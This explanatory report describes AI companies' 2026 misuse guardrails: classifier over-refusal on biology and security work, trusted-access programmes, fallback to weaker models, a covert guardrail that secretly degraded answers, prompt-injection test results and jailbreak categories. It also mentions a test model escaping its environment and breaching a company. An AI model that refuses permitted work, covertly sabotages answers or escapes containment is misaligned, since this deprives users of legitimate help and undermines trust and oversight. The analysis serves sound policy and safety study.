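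The line used to depend on how hard the flaw was to find. It now depends on the kind of task, which a classifier can judge much more easily. The drawback is that Fable 5.1 may now give anyone flaws that no other public model would find, which Anthropic had tried to prevent in July.

Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity guardrails. Some of that reduction comes from allowing a task that the guardrails used to block, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier has become.

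### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions connected with biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided this might no longer be enough, because the models had become better at real scientific work and because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research. At launch, the guardrails therefore rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they related to weapons.

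*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from the time of the launch, illustrates how broad this was. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for AI models, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's guardrails blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
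| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions, including the blocked ones.

The guardrails blocked school biology more often than virology, a difference the test report stresses, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap of four could easily be chance. Most of the blocks were probably intentional, since Anthropic had meant to block nearly all biology, though the report treats them as mistakes. No computer security questions were blocked, which fits Anthropic's categories, because they count education as benign. This doesn't show that the cybersecurity classifier was accurate on practical work, since exam questions contain no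 code to attack or defend.

Blocked questions distorted comparisons between models. Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that its score fell to 55.56%, and its rank to 94th, when independent testers counted blocked questions as failures.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to release the model with a classifier that would block some legitimate biology questions. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and most people wanted Fable 5 for something other than biology. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate people, but considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic.

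In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks.

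The new classifier reduced fallbacks by 85%. If it still catches nearly everything that Anthropic wants to restrict, the great majority of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic had no reason to restrict, except as a precaution. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much it misses. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive line.

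Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted for ordinary users. In these fields, useful and dangerous work can involve the same steps. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic accepts that, because of these restrictions, the public version of Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

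### How often the guardrails fire

Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, put the average at less than 5% of sessions. This is a different measure from the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the production system they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 0.05% was a share of single queries, and that system looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's guardrails also covered cybersecurity, most ordinary biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. A session can also contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering a guardrail, independently of the others, the chance of at least one trigger in a session of 20 would be

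1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The launch figure includes correct blocks as well as false positives, and it is an average over all users. A novelist might go months without a fallback, while a biology student in June would have had one in nearly every session.

Anthropic's more recent figures mostly show how much less often its guardrails block harmless requests, not how many they still block. In September it reported that the biology guardrails on Fable 5 and 5.1 fired 85% less often than at launch on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, in addition to the 60% reduction in cybersecurity. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, is easier to interpret, but it doesn't count requests blocked by the classifiers around the model.

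Over-refusal, the needless refusal of harmless requests, can also get worse again. In June, Anthropic changed a separate guardrail on the development of advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted those classifiers to new threats.

### Blocked in ordinary work

The strongest complaints come from people who defend computer systems. In August 2026, Axios reported that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). In *The safety penalty* (2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco says the main harm is lost time. When a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain how an exploit works, an analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps while the attack is still going on.

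Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but the change delayed their response. Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running such models, and a hospital or town council in the same position would probably have had no replacement ready.

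Bianco also points out that attackers avoid this penalty, because they can use open-weight models with few restrictions. This objection is serious where an open model can do the job nearly as well, but it has less force for tasks that only the strongest commercial models can manage, since attackers can't do those with open models. Open models seem able to do much of what Bianco describes, such as unscrambling malware, nearly as well as commercial ones.

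Developers who don't work in security run into the same guardrails. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a blog post from November 2026, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a guardrail stopped the work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

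Anthropic classes repairing a known flaw as benign, so this looks like a plain mistake by the classifier. The engineer's second complaint is harder to resolve. When someone publishes an exploit for software that a company uses, the company needs to know whether attackers could adapt it to the company's own product. Finding out may mean adapting the exploit, which is the high-risk work Anthropic means to block.

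Anthropic had promoted the new models for drug discovery, but the drug-design results in its launch announcement came from Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. The August update helped students and patients a great deal, but it helped virologists and drug developers much less.

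Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would loosen the guardrails over time.

None of this shows how common the problem is, because people write about being blocked but rarely about work that goes uninterrupted. The complaints are more useful as evidence of where the guardrails fail. Both the complaints and the measurements indicate that wrongful blocks are concentrated in a few professions.

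### Trusted access as the companies' reply

The companies' main answer is to find out who is asking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of unknown people who request a working exploit intend to misuse it, compared with 0.01% of verified security staff. If H is 1,000 times C, the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.1%, so the company should refuse the unknown people and help the verified staff. For ransomware, H might be 100,000 times C, which would lower the cut-off to 0.001%, and the company should then refuse even the verified staff.

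OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that restrictions on ambiguous requests, such as finding flaws in a user's code, had hindered people with honest purposes.

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared responses to the same requests at different levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a script to check whether a website was running an affected version. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

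The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the verified user and offered to help check systems the user owned. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model OpenAI had given to a limited group of defenders, complied.

OpenAI reorganised the programme in August, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out its two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as linking exploits together or getting past a login.

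| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference, because Sol's own training led it to refuse nearly all of these requests. A company that wants to help professionals with such work therefore has to change the model as well as the software around it. The figures don't measure how well Daybreak Blue works for ordinary defence, because the test contained only requests for offensive work.

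In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when a user asked for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief could use the same tool, so at this level OpenAI depends heavily on knowing its users. It verifies their identity, limits what they may use the model for, asks for legal declarations and monitors activity. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key, because a criminal who stole an account would gain all the access its owner had been granted.

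According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval also covers only a particular person or service, project and model, and someone with Blue access must apply separately for Red. If activity looks suspicious, OpenAI can suspend access for up to seven days while it investigates, although users may appeal. A company that builds a product on these models is supposed to give each of its customers a separate identifier. If it doesn't, OpenAI may cut off the whole company because of one customer's behaviour.

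Since October 2026, each of the three tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has included Mythos as well as the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The details in the table come from Anthropic.

| Tier | Work that it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
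| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual applicant shows a government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it meets certain security standards. For Red Team Access, these standards include background checks on staff, and a testing firm must also prove its record, for example with a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it discovered.

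Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns approved users that the guardrails will sometimes block work that their tier allows.

Passing the identity check does not guarantee a place. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the abilities on or use them for another purpose.

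Access programs for biology have followed more slowly. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants when it released Fable 5.1. Life-science researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Members get guardrails suited to professional research and development, but the guardrails for other subjects, such as cybersecurity, stay in place. OpenAI has a similar program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. It assesses their biosafety and security controls and their planned work, then allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard guardrails can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

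### Objections to verification

The ./techtipsy engineer knew about Anthropic's programme but refused to apply, partly because of the wait of several working days. In October, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within seven working days, and it has since reduced the target for Defense Access to two days. That is reasonable for someone planning ahead, but it would not have helped an organisation that, like Hugging Face, discovered in the middle of an attack that its model refused its requests.

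The engineer also objected to handing over a passport or identity card, which might leak, and compared the model to a kitchen knife, which anyone can buy without showing ID. The comparison leaves out scale, since one person with an automated hacking tool can attack thousands of systems. But the worry about leaks is reasonable, and checking someone's ID doesn't reveal what they intend to do. It mainly makes misuse easier to trace and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name.

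Data retention is a more specific problem for security work. Anthropic normally stores programme members' conversations, as it does for all traffic on its most capable models. If a company is searching its own product for flaws, these conversations may amount to a list of weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet. An organisation that already has an exemption from this rule for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, although the engineer believed that applicants had to give up any exemption. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Neither option helps a small company much if it doesn't qualify for an exemption. OpenAI's scheme doesn't automatically include an exemption either.

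Small defenders also face limits on the work they can do. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, however experienced they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two testers with professional certificates, so someone who works alone doesn't qualify. Membership normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a consultant using the model for clients needs a further approval for each service.

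These rules are understandable, because a one-person firm is easy to invent and hard to check, but they favour organisations that can already afford a security team. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the programme, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The fund may help fix more flaws in software that small companies depend on, but it doesn't give independent testers access to the restricted tools.

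## Rerouting requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request from a user without trusted access, the company may send it to a less capable model than the one the user chose. This is called a fallback. The user usually gets a complete answer, though a weaker one than the chosen model could have given. In a refusal, the chosen model itself declines, and the user gets no answer or only part of one.

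Companies also switch between models for reasons unrelated to misuse. To save money, a company may send easy questions to a small model and keep the expensive one for hard questions. Fallback can send hard questions to the weaker model, since the requests that look most dangerous are often the ones where a strong model would help most. In September 2025, OpenAI started sending some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model that it expected to answer with more care. That switch was meant to protect the user, whereas fallback is meant to protect other people from what the user might do.

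### Why a weaker answer can be better than none

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this because Opus 4.8 couldn't complete the high-risk requests. An attacker would therefore get only what Opus 4.8 could provide, while an honest user would still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

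Fallback also changes how cautious a company can afford to be. The earlier formula for blocking compared H, the harm done by answering a dangerous request, with C, the cost of blocking a harmless one. Let h be the harm done when the fallback model answers a dangerous request, and c the cost to an honest user of getting its weaker answer. If p is again the probability that a request is dangerous, rerouting is better than letting the strong model answer when

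p × (H − h) > (1 − p) × c

and better than blocking when

(1 − p) × (C − c) > p × h

The table shows the best choice for two fallback models, with invented values of 1,000 for H, 1 for C and 0.2 for c.

| Fallback model | Let the strong model answer | Reroute | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly harmless (h = 1) | p below 0.02% | p from 0.02% to 44% | p above 44% |
| Half as dangerous as the strong model (h = 500) | p below 0.04% | p from 0.04% to 0.16% | p above 0.16% |

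Without a fallback model, the company should block a request once the probability that it is dangerous reaches about 0.1%. With a nearly harmless fallback, it can start rerouting at about 0.02% and needs to block only when the probability is just under 50%. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to reroute most biology questions in June, even though blocking them all would have been much harder to justify. If the fallback model is half as dangerous as the strong one, rerouting is the best choice only in a narrow range of probabilities.

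### When the fallback model is a risk itself

In Anthropic's launch tests, fallback removed Fable 5's extra hacking ability but left the ability Opus 4.8 already had. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when the guardrails blocked flagged requests. With fallback switched on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the same model without those guardrails, scored far higher at developing exploits.

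Opus 4.8 was public, so rerouting requests to it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get by choosing it themselves. If Opus 4.8 was too dangerous for the public, the mistake was releasing it, and fallback from a newer model can't correct that.

The fallback model also needs good guardrails. If someone asks Fable 5.2 for help with a biological weapon, its classifiers pass the request to Opus 5, and Anthropic relies on Opus 5's narrower weapons classifiers to block it. On less extreme requests, the older model may be more likely to help than the newer one. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a finding from Anthropic's tests that Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse for alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) with fallbacks than without them. The fallback models had answered some requests that the stronger model would have refused.

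Fallback is hardest to justify when a model works as an agent. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, hoping that someone else's agent will follow them. In one of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests on Fable 5.1, the classifiers rerouted 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through an answer from the fallback model. In a test where the agent operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through the fallback model. On another prompt-injection test, however, rerouting did no harm, and Fable 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had measured.

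paddo concludes that fallback is the weakest link in the system. That goes a little too far, because the classifiers reroute the requests that look most suspicious, and nobody knows how many of those attacks would have succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. But limiting the model's ability doesn't help much here. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can leak a password without being a brilliant programmer, so the harm depends mostly on what the agent has access to.

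### OpenAI's rerouting and what replaced it

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used automated classifiers to detect signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that it sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with less hacking ability. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI rerouted all of its requests. Developers could then regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme.

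OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. It also recognised that trusted access wouldn't suit everyone, and planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. With account-level penalties, a developer whose ordinary work resembles hacking can lose the better model for all requests after a few false alarms.

At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line coding tool displayed a notice when a request was rerouted. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other products within days, and developers could already check their request logs to see which model had answered. For a short time, though, some users may have received answers from GPT-5.2 without an on-screen notice.

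Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced automatic rerouting with extra checks. When a request to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra looks risky, the user sees a message that it needs additional safety checks, which can take longer. If the answer passes, it continues. Otherwise, the system withholds it. OpenAI says on its help page about these checks that the message doesn't mean the user has broken any rules.

While the user waits, Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. The user can accept to save time but doesn't have to, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control.

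This probably suits most honest users better, because when the extra check corrects a false alarm, they get a delayed answer rather than a weaker one. But if the extra check is also wrong, they get no answer from the chosen model.

OpenAI can still place milder restrictions on whole accounts. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on all its requests, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, the coding tool, can also slow the same person's ChatGPT conversations. The checks stop after a period without further risky activity.

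### Anthropic's choice of fallback model

Anthropic kept automatic fallback and extended it to more models. The table combines Anthropic's rules for its Opus models with those in its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and the newest Fable model, 5.2.

| Type of request | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
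| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; similar guardrails to Opus 4.8 |
| Building frontier AI models, the most advanced kind | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 can answer the biology requests rerouted from Fable 5, but not the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to a dangerous biological discovery. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is capable enough to need a fallback model itself. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

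Matching the fallback model to the field is sensible, but it disadvantages honest users more over time. Opus 4.8 still answers the flagged cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5.2, as it did for Fable 5 in June. If Opus 4.8 keeps that role while the main models improve, each new release will widen the gap between the model a wrongly flagged user chose and the one that answers.

In June, suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model were also rerouted to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning instead of rerouting them. A rival company could probably learn something useful from a weaker model's reasoning too, so rerouting protects less against copying than against someone who wants a working exploit.

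In Anthropic's own apps, a fallback goes like this:

1. The classifiers flag the request or something else the model has read.
2. The system runs the same request on the fallback model in the same conversation.
3. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back.

Switching back to the stronger model may not help, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trip the classifier again. Editing the earlier message often solves this. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or send it to a weaker model manually. If the weaker model's guardrails also block the request, the main options left are to reword it or apply for trusted access.

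### What developers see and pay

Developers who use Claude through the API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to the model, have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns no answer, or only the part written before the classifier stopped it. The response gives a refusal as the reason and usually includes a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* uses "refusal" for these classifier blocks, even though the model itself may have been willing to answer.

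A developer can ask Anthropic's servers to retry flagged requests automatically. The developer can name up to three fallback models from a permitted list, or let Anthropic choose one for each category. The response includes the name of the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another.

A switch can also happen in the middle of an answer. If the program displays the text as the model writes it, the fallback model receives the unfinished text and continues from there. If the program waits for the finished answer, the fallback model starts again without the earlier attempt.

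After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids trying the original model each time when its classifiers would probably block the conversation again, but it also means that one false alarm can affect many later answers. Those answers don't contain the marker for a switch, because no switch took place during them, so a developer has to check the usage record to see which models ran.

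Developers can easily overlook refusals. The API reports a refused request as a successful response, so software that only checks for errors won't detect it. Developers also have to set up fallback separately for every part of a program that sends requests, including any agents that the main agent starts. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal.

Anthropic has made some refusals more expensive since launch. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) said that requests blocked before any output were free. Anthropic now charges for these requests if the classifier flagged them for biology, building frontier AI models or extracting reasoning, but not if it flagged them for cybersecurity. It also charges for answers blocked partway through, whatever the category.

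The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past the guardrails, which may involve many refused requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. That might discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. An honest researcher with a 100,000-token conversation could pay about $1 for one false alarm, then pay again for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic limits this cost by charging only in the categories where it measures the fewest false alarms.

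Anthropic also gives a credit for part of the cost of switching. Normally, a model can reuse its stored work on the earlier conversation at a tenth of the usual input price. A fallback model has no stored work, so it must process the whole conversation again, and storing the result costs at least 1.25 times the usual price. At launch, Anthropic charged the one-tenth rate for the switch to Opus 4.8, which made this part of the bill at least 12 times smaller.

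### The guardrail that users could not see

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a different kind of guardrail for requests for help building frontier AI models. The model still answered these requests, but the guardrail deliberately made the answers worse without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage of the 319-page system card in which Anthropic had disclosed this. The public could therefore know that the guardrail existed, but a user could not tell when it was active.

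The passage listed three ways to weaken an answer: changing the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, and using a small set of extra trained parameters to alter the model's behaviour. Response steering also changes the prompt, but to make an answer safer rather than less effective.

The guardrail covered requests for help with tasks such as designing AI chips, building the systems that spread training over many processors, and preparing for pretraining. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

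Anthropic restricted this work partly because it worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems as risky as its own but with weaker guardrails, although it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a guardrail would avoid helping those most willing to break this rule. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also wanted to preserve the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

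None of these reasons requires secrecy. Anthropic explained the secrecy separately, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible guardrail to find out what triggers it, so making one robust takes time. A hidden guardrail can be narrower, and Anthropic had chosen one so that it could release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

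The objections came from across the field. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for research in such an underhand way, and described Anthropic as "anti-science".
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify a monopoly.
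- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. The frontier would keep advancing, and the imbalance of power would grow.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would also hinder the AI side of research into diseases such as cancer.

Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply equally to an open restriction. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, makes the clearest case against secrecy itself. Users who are wrongly given a weakened answer pay full price for it and can't tell whether the cause is the restriction, a hard problem or a badly written prompt, so they don't know to go elsewhere, as they would after an open refusal.

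An engineer training a small model to read hospital scans might ask how to divide the work among eight processors, and the classifier might mistake this for frontier development. If the system openly blocks the request, the engineer loses a few minutes finding another model. If it openly falls back to Opus, the engineer gets an answer with a label showing that it may be worth checking elsewhere. If it covertly weakens the answer, the design might be poor, and the engineer could spend a week looking for the fault in the hospital's data.

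mkotlikov also argues that the figure of 0.03% is little comfort. It estimates how often the guardrail would act, not how often it would act on the wrong person, and nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct as well, because users can't report false alarms that they don't know about. Anthropic normally relies partly on such reports to improve its classifiers.

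A hidden guardrail could still be useful against a small number of determined opponents. Someone trying to get around a block learns from every refusal, and a guardrail that gives no sign of acting takes that information away. But it works only by misleading everyone it acts on, including people it flags by mistake, and it gives all other users in the field a reason to distrust any poor answer.

Early prototypes also showed that it is hard to weaken a model without side effects. According to Anthropic, they caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model's output. The version it launched did not increase signs of apparent distress.

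Anthropic reversed its decision the day after launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests about frontier AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would get a reason for each block. Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this category altogether.

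The open guardrail produced the extra false positives that Anthropic had warned of, but the increase may have been temporary. By September, Anthropic counted frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it didn't publish the rates. If that is right, a few months of work gave the open guardrail much of the precision that the hidden one was expected to have.

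### Testing a model that may not have answered

Even open fallback makes a model hard to measure. A tester who sends a hundred questions to Fable 5 may get ninety answers from Fable 5 and ten from Opus 4.8, all under Fable 5's name.

Anthropic's own tests show how much this can matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a classifier switched the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If the other attempts matched Mythos 5's average, the rerouted ones scored only about 70%:

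(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70

That is well below Opus 4.8's usual result. The classifiers may have flagged harder tasks than average, or switching models partway through may have hurt performance. More than half of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared in ordinary coding tests.

The later Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave a similar result. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity guardrails had intervened. paddo notes that the test covers subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, but no cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

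On two other tests, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task in which the guardrails intervened. It didn't report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench. That test asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which the cybersecurity classifiers block.

Unlike Anthropic, independent testers couldn't test the underlying model, Mythos 5, directly because it wasn't public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they dealt with Fable 5 in June. In Claude Code, Anthropic recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Through the API, they could either score a blocked question as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer it.

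These choices produced different scores for the same model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8. It included those answers, and Fable 5 came first. Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score averages many subjects, so it fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though Fable 5's score on graduate-level science collapsed, as described earlier.

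Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, found that the guardrails intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes midway. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over, and 15.8% when Opus 4.8 worked alone. These figures don't cleanly measure how much switching lowers performance, because the flagged tasks were not a random sample.

For the same reason, testers can't measure the underlying model's ability just by leaving out the rerouted questions. That removes most of the biology and cybersecurity questions, which makes it a different test. It is reasonable to include them and measure the product customers use, but the result can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

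Users can mistake changes in rerouting for changes in the model. When Fable 5 returned to the public in July after its suspension, many users complained that it had become less capable. paddo reports that an outside group, BridgeBench, repeated its tests and traced the difference to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, rather than to any change in Fable 5 itself.

Developers have since updated testing software to track rerouting. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect records which model produced each answer and counts the switches in each task. It also warns that a refusal normally scores zero, the same as a genuine failure, so testers can set the tool to report an error instead.

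No such tool could have detected the hidden guardrail, because Fable 5 was still the model that answered. Anyone using the public version to measure how well AI can help build more advanced AI would have recorded a low score and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

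## How well guardrails withstand attempts to bypass them

Jailbreaks differ in what they give an attacker. One may get a model to point out a software flaw that any scanner would find, while another gets it to carry out most of a break-in. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model of this kind. Testing therefore focuses on how much work a jailbreak takes and how much dangerous help it unlocks.

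### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A user might get help finding a flaw that several other models could also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing an exploit for a particular program, but doesn't help with the attacker's next task. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, so the attacker can use it at every step.

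People define a "universal" jailbreak differently, which affects how they report their results. For Fable 5, Anthropic means one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Davies, a researcher at UK AISI, also stresses the length of the interaction in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, describing a recipe that reliably produces harmful, accurate help through a process that needs many exchanges with the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates the two properties. It defines universality as the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and depth as whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent.

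A jailbreak that gets answers to almost any single hacking question but fails on long tasks would therefore count as universal by CNAS's definition, but probably not by Davies's. UK AISI found something close to this in Fable 5.

### Unbroken after how much effort

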